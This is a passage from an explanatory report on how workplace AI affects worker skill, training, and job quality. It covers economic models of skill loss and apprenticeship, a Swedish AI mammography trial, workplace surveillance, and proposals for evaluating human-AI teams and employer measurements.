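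Workers can learn on the job while using AI. After months with an AI assistant, call-centre agents still worked faster when it broke down. They had to judge and adapt its suggestions, and they handled similar problems every day. A programmer whose AI agent delivers finished code gets much less of this practice. Deadlines also push workers towards the habits that went with the worst quiz scores, though most people in the fractions trial asked for answers even without time pressure.

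A better test would give AI to a random half of a company's recruits for a year and then have both groups work without it for a week. Until someone runs this test, the safest conclusion from the trials is that when a job requires people to understand a particular task, they should do enough of it themselves to learn it.

### When losing a skill does little harm

Many people navigate worse than they did before satellite navigation, and most of them lose little by it. The phone is nearly always there, it is usually right, and a wrong turn costs a few minutes. Whether the same holds at work depends on how often the tool is available, how much it adds and how much skill its users lose. If the AI adds g to a person's results whenever it is running, runs for a share p of the work, and lowers her underlying skill by d, then overall results improve only if

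p × g > d

Suppose AI did lower the Polish doctors' unaided detection rate by six percentage points. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such systems raised detection by 8.1 points on average. With that gain, the doctors would find more adenomas than before if they used AI in more than about 74 per cent of examinations. But in the Polish centres AI added only about three points, so the doctors would find fewer adenomas than before even if they used it in every examination.

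The tool also has to be reliable, or its users need enough skill to notice when it's wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer used to correct half its mistakes, raising accuracy to 97.5 per cent. If she loses practice and corrects only a fifth of them, accuracy falls to 96 per cent, and she may not realise that she has got worse. The developers' poor results on finding faults therefore matter more than forgetting how to spell a command would.

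Some skills are worth having even if a machine always does the task, because people need them to learn others. A calculator can add fractions, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a pupil who doesn't understand fractions will struggle with algebra. An experienced engineer who stops writing routine code still knows what good code looks like, at least for a while. But a new engineer who has never written any may only be able to learn this by doing the work her employer has given to the AI.

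Even when losing a skill doesn't harm output, workers can lose the extra pay it earned them, as taxi drivers did when navigation apps spread.

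## Can AI raise output now and lower it later?

Suppose an AI tool raises a worker's output by 20 per cent, but her skill declines by 5 per cent a year because she gets less practice. After t years, her output is 1.2 × 0.95^t times its original level, so it drops below that level in the fourth year. Over ten years, the tool would lower her total output by about 6 per cent, but a manager whose bonus depends on the first two years would still adopt it, because output over that period would be about 14 per cent higher.

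The tool may also improve. If the factor by which it multiplies her output grows by 6 per cent a year, this slightly more than makes up for the lost skill (1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007), so her output never falls below its original level, although she depends on the tool more and more.

| Years since adoption | Her output without the tool | With a tool that stays the same | With a tool that improves |
|---|---|---|---|
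| 0 | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 90 | 108 | 122 |
| 4 | 81 | 98 | 123 |
| 10 | 60 | 72 | 129 |

Losing access to the tool would cut her output by a sixth at first, and by more than half after ten years with the improving version.

### One worker's choice

The illustration takes her use of the tool as given. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, let someone choose how much a worker uses AI, knowing exactly what it will do to her skill. If she uses AI for a share u of her work, and S is what she could produce without it, her output is

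output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first term is her own work and the second is what she produces with AI. The α part is the same at any skill level, as when AI drafts a report from a template. The β × S part grows with her skill, as in strategy work, where a veteran consultant gets more out of AI because she knows what to ask. The γ term reflects diminishing returns, since people delegate the easiest tasks first.

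Her skill gradually moves towards a level that depends on how much she still practises:

change in skill per year = κ × (M × (1 − u) − S)

M is a worker's full potential and κ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If she uses AI for half her work, her skill ends up at half her full potential. If κ is 0.3 per year, she gets halfway to her new level in about 2.3 years.

Suppose M, α, β and γ are all 1, so the worker produces 1 without AI. She plans ten years ahead and discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. Her manager expects to stay for three years and discounts the future at 33 per cent a year.

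| Compared with never using AI | If the worker chooses | If the manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 26% |
| Output at first | +11% | +19% |
| Skill in the long run | −12.5% | −26% |
| Output in the long run | −1.6% | −7% |
| All future output, discounted at the worker's rate | +1.6% | −0.3% |

The worker knowingly accepts lower output in the long run because she produces more than before for about seven years, and those gains are worth more to her than the later losses. Warning her about skill loss wouldn't change her decision, because in the model she already knows about it. Real workers may underestimate the loss and adopt AI by mistake. If her manager decided, she would use AI twice as much, and the manager would leave before most of the damage appeared. She would then be slightly worse off than if nobody had adopted AI, which Caosun and Aral call the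 augmentation trap. With these numbers, she falls into it if her manager plans less than about 3.3 years ahead.

The last row of the table assumes she receives the value of everything she produces. If she earned a fixed salary, her employer would receive the early gains and she would be left with only the loss of skill.

Long-run losses come from tools of middling quality. In this example, she wouldn't use AI if α were below 0.75, and she would produce more with AI even in the long run if α were above 1.25. Between these values, the tool is good enough to adopt but not to make up for the skill she loses. AI that keeps improving can move out of this range.

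Workers' results can also diverge. If β is below 1, AI helps the least skilled most, so they use it most and practise least. This narrows the gap between workers at first but can later widen it permanently. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, people who start with more than a third of their potential skill eventually reach all of it, while those who start with less lose all their skill. That threshold is higher under a manager with a shorter time horizon, so the same junior worker might become an expert under one manager but not another.

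Firms can reduce these losses by speeding up learning, for example by having staff practice regularly without AI or by keeping the tool from juniors until they know the basics. They can tie managers' pay to what their staff can do several years later. They can also make results depend more on skill, for instance by having junior lawyers write their own analysis before they see the AI's. That usually lowers output somewhat at first, so a manager judged on this quarter's results has a reason to avoid it.

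All these results depend on the assumption that people learn nothing while they work with AI. Suppose instead that an hour with AI teaches the worker some fraction of what an hour without it would. In the example, her long-run loss disappears once that fraction exceeds a fifth, even though she would use AI more. If her manager chooses how much she uses it, the fraction has to exceed about a third. Caosun and Aral give customer-service scripting as an example of work where automation leaves people worse off, but call-centre agents with an AI assistant learned enough to stay faster when it broke down. One test Caosun and Aral propose is to give some managers short-term bonuses and others targets over several years. If they are right, staff whose managers get short-term bonuses should use AI more and lose more skill.

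### When a better tool lowers output

Caosun and Aral compare using AI with not using it. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) studies the effect of improving the AI. In its model, workers think only about today's task and stop when a little more output isn't worth the extra effort. Better AI gets them to that point sooner, so they put in less effort. Effort builds skill, which otherwise fades at a constant rate.

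With two skill levels, and AI good enough that only novices still need to make an effort, long-run output per worker is

average output = novice's output + share of skilled workers × their advantage over novices

Suppose novices produce 100 units, skilled workers produce 110, and half the workforce is skilled, so average output is 105. With a better tool, skilled workers produce 115, and novices still produce 100 but with less effort. If fewer people then become skilled and the skilled share of the workforce drops to a quarter, average output falls to 103.75, even though nobody produces less at a given level of skill.

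A small improvement in the tool lowers output if it shrinks the share of skilled workers by a larger percentage than it raises their advantage. This can happen only if skill fades fast enough, because otherwise nearly everyone eventually becomes skilled. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem to affect new and advanced skills, such as using an unfamiliar programming library, more than basic ones.

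The result also requires that workers don't put the effort they save back into their work. If they put it into the harder parts of the job, as in Gans and Goldfarb's focus mechanism, they would keep learning. An employer could test this by giving some teams a weaker AI tool and similar teams a stronger one, then comparing how many trainees in each group later pass a test without AI.

Output can fall even if nobody loses skill, because workers may have to decide how hard to try before they know whether the AI has succeeded. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 and doing it properly takes effort worth 0.2. If the AI fails 30 per cent of the time, the worker does every task properly, but if it fails 10 per cent of the time, she relies on the AI and average output falls from 1 to 0.9. She may prefer this, since she saves 0.2 in effort and loses 0.1 in output, but a client who gets only the output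 is worse off. The problem disappears if she can tell when the AI has failed and do those tasks herself.

### How junior work pays for training

An economy can cope with some experts losing their skills if new ones replace them, but firms need a reason to train those replacements. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) warns that today's gains from AI come mainly from people who developed their judgement before AI existed.

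The economist Gary Becker explained that firms hesitate to pay for general training because a rival can hire the worker once she has the skills. So juniors have often paid for it themselves by working for less than they produce. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, as Garicano notes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer in return for what the partners teach her.

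Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain between a junior who has no savings and a firm that can't rely on her promise to pay later. AI raises the floor, which is how much a junior must know before she adds anything to what AI can do alone. It may also raise the ceiling, which is how much a fully trained worker can produce. What matters is the distance between them:

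expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained worker / output of a junior who knows just enough to outperform AI

If this ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained worker produces Y a year, a junior works unpaid, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. The junior can leave at any time and sell what she has learned so far. To keep her, the firm has to teach her fast enough that her output grows at the rate r. If training lasts T years, she must start at Y × e^(−rT), and the present value of her work is

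value to the firm = T × Y × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of free work, but the junior has to start from a lower level so that there is enough left to teach her. The best length is 1/r years, which means she starts by producing Y/e. If AI can already do work at that level, the firm has to bring her up to the floor straight away, and it then has less left to teach. With r at 20 per cent:

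| | Junior starts at | Trained worker produces | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $37,000 | $100,000 | – | 5 years | $184,000 |
| Higher floor | $60,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 2.6 years | $153,000 |
| Much higher floor | $80,000 | $100,000 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | $89,000 |
| Higher floor and ceiling | $60,000 | $120,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $208,000 |

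If recruiting and teaching a junior costs $120,000, the firm stops training only when the floor reaches $80,000. When the ceiling rises too, training is more profitable than before AI, even though the ratio is only 2. A ratio above e is therefore sufficient for training to continue, but not necessary. Firms could estimate the ratio by comparing what trained staff produce with AI to what AI produces alone, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

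The threat to training arises because juniors have no other way to pay for it. If they could borrow against their future earnings, or commit to working for lower pay after training, firms could still afford to teach them. The fall in hiring of young workers in exposed occupations fits the theory, but it would also occur if firms needed less routine work. Stronger evidence would be firms shortening or abandoning training most where the ratio is lowest, while programmes with outside funding survive in the same occupations.

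### Who learns from whom

Training can get worse even if no junior loses a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, which is judgement that people can't fully write down and that juniors learn by working beside an expert. In the model, each junior eventually becomes exactly as skilled as her mentor.

Every expert who runs a project needs n juniors, and the economy has as many juniors as experts, so only the best 1/n of experts can run projects. If automation cuts n from 4 to 2, juniors learn from the top half of experts instead of the top quarter. Output rises immediately, because machines do the routine work better and more experts can run projects. But the best experts now train two juniors each instead of four, and the remaining juniors learn from experts who previously weren't good enough to run projects.

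In the long run, skill in this model follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far more skilled than the rest. The long-run growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of n, so cutting n from 4 to 2 halves it, even though every junior still has a job.

Automation can also speed up growth if it lets experts run more projects. An expert who runs two projects with two juniors each still trains four people, and one who runs three trains six. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better, perhaps because AI saves too little time or because experts have limited attention. Technology that creates new tasks for juniors raises growth even without more projects, because the best experts then hire more juniors.

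Juniors would pay to train with the best experts, but their wages can't go below zero. The best experts therefore don't take full account of what their juniors would later gain, and they automate too many training places. If juniors could pay, the experts would automate fewer of them.

Ide cites some evidence that mentors matter. In a study of a Fortune 500 company, younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. This supports one part of the model, but it doesn't show that AI is sending juniors to worse mentors. The only evidence for that so far is anecdotes about graduates taking jobs at mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. To test the theory, researchers would have to track which firms and mentors juniors end up with, because counts of junior jobs don't show this.

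### Knowledge that nobody is paid to share

A programmer who tracks down and fixes a rare bug in her own system can post the explanation on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Many others can then use it, but she gets little of that benefit. Economists call the benefit to others a positive externality, and people tend to supply too little of anything that has one.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this externality. Good decisions require general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. When people make an effort to learn, they gain knowledge of their own case and add to the general knowledge everyone shares. AI agents give advice about the particular case, so people make less effort and still decide well. But general knowledge goes out of date as the world changes,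 and people who make less effort replace it more slowly. Eventually the AI's advice loses its value too, because nobody can use it without general knowledge.

Knowledge collapse here means that general knowledge disappears entirely. (*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* uses the term for a different process, in which people come to rely on AI output that clusters around typical ideas.) Whether general knowledge can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls by 1 per cent. Suppose general knowledge is already scarce and then halves. In the model, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of what it was, and the reward for learning falls to about 71 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half as much effort as before, so knowledge recovers, but with an elasticity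 of 6 they make only an eighth as much, and it keeps shrinking. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, where effort also falls to a quarter and so matches the effort needed.

If the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge may keep it, but once AI advice is accurate enough, that knowledge collapses no matter how much the society started with. Below 4, this kind of collapse cannot happen in the model, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge and, beyond some point, leaves people worse off.

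An elasticity of 4 is high, since a 10 per cent fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the real figure. It is probably lower in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training sets a minimum level of effort. The exact threshold also depends on the model's equations, so a measured elasticity of 3 wouldn't prove that knowledge was safe.

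The same critique objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar relax this assumption in an extension where AI generates some knowledge. General knowledge never falls to zero in that version, but their other conclusions still hold as long as AI is an imperfect substitute for human learning. That condition becomes harder to defend as AI does more research. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins adds that the model has no overlapping generations and argues that including them would change its stability results.

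The main evidence so far is that people share less in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent decline on Stack Overflow, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar report a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines show that people have changed where they look for help, but not that they know less, because many of the missing questions may have been repeats. A more informative measure would be whether public solutions to new problems, such as bugs in recently released software, now take longer to appear.

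MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents while general knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. This drastic remedy would deny people good advice to prevent a collapse that may never happen. A gentler remedy is to improve how people pool what they learn, which always makes them better off in the model.

### Tools that teach and firms that train

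These models rest on pessimistic assumptions about learning, but tools for thinking have not always reduced skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. Aouad and colleagues suggest that AI tutors may help most where human teachers are scarce. Workers may also replace one skill with another. Caosun and Aral's model leaves this out, but they acknowledge that a programmer who delegates routine code might lose fluency in the language while getting better at designing systems and checking AI's work.

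AI that teaches well would also make training cheaper. In the apprenticeship example, the firm stopped training when the floor reached $80,000, because a junior's work was worth $89,000 and recruiting and teaching her cost $120,000. If AI tutoring cut that cost to $80,000, the firm would profit from training again. AI can therefore both take away the work that pays for training and reduce the cost firms must recover.

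Firms can profit from training even if juniors produce little at first, as long as their pay later rises by less than their output. Pay lags output in this way when other employers can't easily judge a worker's skill or when changing jobs is difficult or expensive. Suppose training costs $60,000 and raises a worker's output by $30,000 a year but her pay by only $18,000. The firm keeps $12,000 a year and recovers the $60,000 if she stays for five years. If AI halves the cost of training, she needs to stay for only two and a half years. But Caosun and Aral point out that if other employers won't pay for her skill, she has less reason to protect it.

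A shortage of experts would also push up their pay and give more people a reason to train. This could correct the shortage in occupations that people can learn in a year or two. In occupations that take a decade to learn, it may happen too late, because the experts who could have taught the next generation may have retired or lost the skill.

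## How can one judge whether an augmentation design will last?

A design can raise output this year and still fail later, because the people who check the AI may slowly lose the skill to do so. An employer therefore has to measure some things when it introduces the AI and others for years afterwards.

### Six conditions

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) proposes six conditions that a design must meet to count as augmentation. The conditions apply to a whole workflow, meaning all the steps people and AI take to produce a result, because AI can save time on one step and add work to another.

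| Condition | When to check | What it requires | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | At deployment | Gains remain after counting checks, rework and recovery from errors | The work has only moved elsewhere |
| Meaningful human control | At deployment | People have the skill, time, information and authority to overrule the AI, and can carry on without it | Approval becomes a formality |
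| Accountability and recovery | At deployment | Particular people answer for decisions, and there is a fallback | Errors have no owner, and an outage stops the work |
| Learning | Over years | Workers still build expertise and judgement | Workers come to depend on the AI |
| Career pathways | Over years | Entry-level jobs and routes to promotion survive | Junior roles disappear |
| Job purpose | Over years | Workers stay motivated and have a say in their work | AI gets the desirable tasks and people get the rest |

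Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to draft a contract and an AI does it in ten minutes. She then spends an hour checking the draft and 40 minutes correcting it, and a colleague spends half an hour on a clause the AI couldn't handle. Drafting takes 2 hours 50 minutes less, but the firm saves only 40 minutes overall.

The first three conditions also need to be rechecked regularly, because they depend on the other three. If AI takes over the tasks through which juniors develop their judgement, a workflow can pass every check at deployment and fail ten years later, even though its procedures haven't changed.

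The framework came out of a 2026 workshop of researchers, companies and officials, and nobody has yet validated it as a measure. Wu and colleagues don't test whether workflows that meet the conditions last longer than others. They leave thresholds to each sector and give no rule for weighing one condition against another, so two assessors could disagree about a tool that opened a career to nurses but closed one to junior doctors. For now, the conditions are more useful as a list of questions than as a score.

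### How much to hand over

Wu and colleagues name three properties of a task that should determine how much of it people delegate. Verifiability is whether a qualified person can inspect the result and spot a failure. Reversibility is whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm. The stakes are what happens if the decision is wrong or late, or if the people it affects can't easily contest it.

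These properties correspond to quantities in the researcher's rule for delegating a task to AI. Verifiability determines how long she spends checking and how many failures she misses, while reversibility and stakes determine how much harm a missed failure does. A travel agent can safely let AI draft an itinerary because she can read and change it. But she should approve any purchase of non-refundable tickets herself, even if the AI plans trips well.

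Wu and colleagues use the example of a social survey. An AI interviewer rewords questions, asks follow-ups and makes a first attempt at categorizing the answers. Researchers decide what the survey is for, limit how far the AI may improvise, and interpret the findings. Approving the final tables would give them only weak control, because the AI's wording may have influenced the answers. They therefore need a record of what it asked each person. They should also categorize some answers themselves before seeing the AI's attempt, because its suggestions could sway them and because junior researchers learn judgement from this work.

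### Breast screening in Sweden

A randomised trial of AI in breast screening provides unusually good evidence on some of the six conditions. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in those with higher scores. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total, and one radiologist read almost all the others. This design fits the three properties of a task fairly well. Further tests can correct a needless recall, but a missed cancer may grow for up to two years before the next screening. The AI therefore replaced the second reader mainly where cancer was unlikely,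 and a person still looked at every image.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the detection rates and the number of readings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
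| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In both the interim results and the full trial, radiologists found more cancers with no significant rise in false alarms, while doing 44 per cent fewer readings.

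The drop in cancers between screenings is less certain. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the journal's press release as published by ecancer, reports a 12 per cent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The researchers set out to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded.

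### Was there a net gain?

The trial counted readings rather than hours, but we can roughly convert readings to hours using times from Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norway's screening programme. At a minute per reading, the 48,444 readings that AI saved would have taken about 807 hours. The AI group also had 83 more recalls and 65 more meetings about difficult cases, which would take about 97 hours at Norwegian rates. The net saving is roughly 710 hours, a little over half a radiologist's working year. It would disappear only if each reading took about 70 per cent longer with AI than without it.

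This saving is smaller than a 44 per cent cut in workload suggests, because reading screening mammograms is a small part of radiologists' work. Hovda and colleagues estimate that it takes up 9 per cent of the total work of Norway's breast radiologists, so halving it would free only 4.5 per cent of their time. On their figures, an increase in the recall rate from 3.2 to about 4.9 per cent would cancel that saving. In Sweden, the recall rate rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent.

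The price of the AI matters too. The researchers are still studying whether the Swedish system is worth its cost. ISPOR's *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening* reports that, in an American model, a different tool cost $303,279 for each additional year of life in full health, which is too much at the tool's current price.

The detection rate alone also doesn't show how much patients benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Apart from chance, the other 65 may be cancers that the next screening would have caught or cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Finding the first kind sooner is useful if earlier treatment works better. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points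 out that the trial was not designed to measure deaths or overdiagnosis. The trial is strong evidence that radiologists found more cancers with less reading, but weaker evidence of net value once costs and patients' later health are included.

### Did the radiologists stay in control?

The radiologists could see the AI's risk score from the start, but they read each image before switching on the AI's marks. They were told to recall women in the highest-risk group, about 1 per cent of examinations, unless the AI was obviously wrong. They recalled only 38.9 per cent of this group, so they overruled the AI about 400 times. Their approval was clearly not a formality, though they may have been wrong to overrule the AI in some cases.

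*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* gives more reason for concern. In this experiment, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer. After discussing difficult cases, they caught 81 per cent of the cancers without AI and 75 per cent with it. They also raised fewer false alarms with AI, clearing 86 per cent of healthy women instead of 67 per cent. The developers had calibrated the AI for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it seems to have made the radiologists more reluctant to recall women. Reviewers can therefore move towards an AI's standards even when they have full authority to disagree with it.

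Radiologists may not know how much they are supposed to disagree with the AI they use. Högberg, Larsson and Lång (2024) surveyed Sweden's breast radiologists in late 2021 for *Engaging with artificial intelligence in mammography screening*. Of the 47 who replied, just over half would trust the AI's assessments to a high or fairly high degree. Högberg and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear what kind of critical checking radiologists are expected to do.

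The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether radiologists working with AI did better than AI would have done alone. Gommers says in a press release published by ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every examination. That is correct, but the study gives no evidence against replacing them either.

The recovery arrangements were good. When the software failed to analyse 342 examinations, the clinics gave these women the standard reading. Radiologists could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues, and Högberg and colleagues describe the radiologist as the person liable for the decision. But falling back on the standard reading requires enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. If a hospital cut its staff to match the lighter workload, it could handle a few hundred failures spread over 20 months but perhaps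 not a week-long outage.

### The years after the trial

Nobody measured how the AI affected the radiologists' skills, careers or job satisfaction. The trial was also poorly suited to studying how beginners learn, since all but two of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience.

Radiologists get less practice when they read fewer examinations. A radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would read about 2,800 if her department shared the remaining work equally. *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a review, reports fears that radiologists who leave normal images to AI will become less familiar with what normal looks like. These are only fears so far, but after AI was introduced, colonoscopy doctors in Poland found fewer growths when working without it, for reasons that remain unclear.

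Cancer detection was 20 per cent higher with AI in the trial's interim results and 29 per cent higher in the full results. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the system, though the difference could also be chance. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, suggests that AI heatmaps could also help to train junior doctors, but finding more cancers with AI switched on would not show that they had learned to find them without it.

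The effect on careers depends on what hospitals do with the time they save. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so hospitals will most likely use the time for other clinical work, which could make the job more varied. In a British survey of radiographers, who take the images, *R-AI-diographers* reports hopes for "less repetitive work" alongside worries that colleagues will depend on AI without noticing its errors. A follow-up study could test the remaining radiologists' skills by giving the same images to those who had worked with AI and to similar colleagues who hadn't, and having each person read them alone.

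### Similar tools, different jobs

The same software can support a worker or control her. A start-up developed Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. The assistant turns a work order into step-by-step prompts and repeats them if necessary. A cleaner with a stubborn grease stain to remove can get advice on the right product and a video of the technique. The tool also uses a camera to check that the job meets the contract and directs the cleaner to anything left undone.

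Amazon uses a phone app called Flex to hire, monitor and dismiss the drivers who deliver its parcels. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that Flex differs little from Empowerment Companion, a technology for cleaners, but they call only Empowerment Companion potentially pro-worker. They think its developers meant to support cleaners' autonomy, whereas Amazon apparently designed Flex for central monitoring and control. They don't know which design works better, or whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion as Amazon uses Flex.

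Intentions are a weak safeguard because a new manager can change them without changing the software. The camera that alerts a cleaner to a missed corner could also give her supervisor a daily count of missed corners. The rules for using the tool are a better guide, including who sees the data, whether managers can use it to discipline people, and whether workers can reject an instruction without penalty. An employer can write these rules into a contract, and workers can check whether managers follow them.

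Monitoring can also lower pay. Suppose slacking off is worth $100 to a worker, and her employer notices with probability q and dismisses her. She will do the work properly only if

value of keeping her job over her next-best option ≥ $100 / q

Suppose a worker gains $100 by slacking off. If her employer notices one time in ten, the job has to be worth $1,000 more to her than the alternative to keep her working. If AI monitoring raises this to one time in two, $200 is enough. The employer can then offer less pay or worse conditions and get the same effort. Acemoglu and colleagues argue, without these numbers, that managers who can enforce compliance have less need to motivate people through generosity or goodwill.

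Acemoglu and colleagues count hundreds of workplace AI surveillance systems. In Colombia, the call-centre company Teleperformance has used cameras in employees' homes. Software logs people as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers screenshots of apparent violations, such as eating at the desk. They also cite research linking surveillance to worse self-reported mental health, and undercover reporting that warehouse workers skipped toilet breaks to keep their jobs. This evidence is limited, because stressful workplaces may also monitor the most, and undercover reporting doesn't establish how common a practice is. But the harm would be easy to miss in output or staffing figures, so an employer has to ask workers about it.

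### Which tasks workers want to hand over

Workers are open to automating some of their work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own occupations. Workers favoured having an AI agent do about 46 per cent of the tasks, even after thinking about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason was to free time for more valuable work. But for nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts considered necessary.

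These answers are useful evidence about job purpose. If a company automates the tasks its staff enjoy and leaves them to correct the AI's work, it has probably made the job worse, even if output rises. Preferences are a poorer guide to pay. A property manager may be glad to give up bookkeeping and gain from it, while a translator may be glad to hand over first drafts but then find that clients pay less for correcting the AI's drafts. People also answer for themselves, so an experienced worker who wants to drop routine tasks may not consider that beginners learn from them.

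### Testing people and AI together

Developers mostly test AI by having it work alone and comparing its score with a human's. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers research towards replacing people, because developers improve what benchmarks measure. The researchers want developers to also test how well people perform with each new model and report the results. Such tests would reward abilities that matter little when AI works alone, such as asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping the user learn. A more accurate AI can make a worse partner if people find it harder to predict when it will fail.

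Kulveit and colleagues would start with software. Participants would fix real problems from public programming projects. The researchers would compare a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working side by side, and a person and an AI taking turns. They would record how many problems each solved, how long it took, and whether people were right when they accepted or rejected the AI's suggestions. To see whether participants had learned anything, the researchers would also have them solve other problems without AI before and after the session.

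One objection to testing AI systems with people is the cost. A computer can run a standard benchmark overnight, but researchers have to recruit and pay people, whose results vary. Suppose people solve 50 per cent of their tasks with one AI and 55 per cent with another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,560 independent attempts with each AI. At an hour per attempt and $50 an hour, one comparison would cost about $156,000. Researchers would need fewer attempts if the same people tried both systems.

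Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers could keep cheap solo tests for basic screening, use simulated people to refine a design, and save real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated people probably show too little bias, fatigue and variety. This is a serious weakness for judging whether augmentation will last, because reviewer fatigue and overconfidence are among the main reasons it fails. People also differ in their skill at using AI, so researchers need a good way to measure that skill before they can compare results fairly.

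Some critics say that good collaboration is subjective, or that the proposal belongs to the established field of human-computer interaction. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers can combine questionnaires with observable results, such as how many errors people catch. They accept that human-computer interaction has good methods, but these often need surveys or trained observers and are hard to apply to hundreds of AI systems.

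A benchmark for human-AI teams should report both the team's score and its lead over the better of the two working alone. Suppose a person alone solves 40 problems out of 100, an AI alone solves 60, and the two together solve 65. A better AI then solves 80 alone and 80 with the person. The team's score has risen by 15, but the person's contribution has fallen from 5 to 0. A benchmark that reported only the team's score would reward the developer for making the person unnecessary.

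Even a good team benchmark measures only part of what makes augmentation last. Testing people before and after one session can show whether they failed to learn, but it can't show whether they will lose a skill over five years or predict how many people an employer will hire.

### Five measurements for an employer

An employer can learn more by observing the same people over several years than it could from a benchmark. It should take its first measurements before introducing the AI and, if possible, give some teams the tool later than others so that it has a comparison group.

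Skill is hardest to measure where failures are rare. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening examinations a year will see about 34 women with cancer. If the share she catches falls by six percentage points, she will miss about two more, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Her hospital would need to test her on images with known answers. But people behave differently when they know a test contains many cancers. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists without AI caught 81 per cent of a set of cancers, while ordinary screening had caught only 61 per cent of the same set. The hospital could mix a few known cases into normal work, with the staff's agreement, or repeat a similar test each year and look only at the change.

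Wu and colleagues suggest that employers keep a record for each workflow, covering what the AI may do, when people overrule it and how they recover from errors. Five measurements would cover most of what such a record needs:

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance | Have staff do a sample of their work without AI at regular intervals | Scores fall, or recruits no longer reach the level that earlier recruits did |
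| Total time | Add up instructing, checking, correcting and colleagues' help for each finished piece of work | The total is no lower than before the AI |
| Error recovery | Plant known mistakes, rehearse an outage, and time how long people take to put things right | Reviewers approve the mistakes, or work stops |
| Junior progression | Track how many beginners the firm hires and how soon they can work unsupervised | Fewer start, or they take longer to become independent |
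| Worker-reported autonomy | Ask anonymously whether people can overrule the AI without penalty and how managers use their data | People follow advice they think is wrong |

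## Do markets favour automation too much, and could policy correct it?

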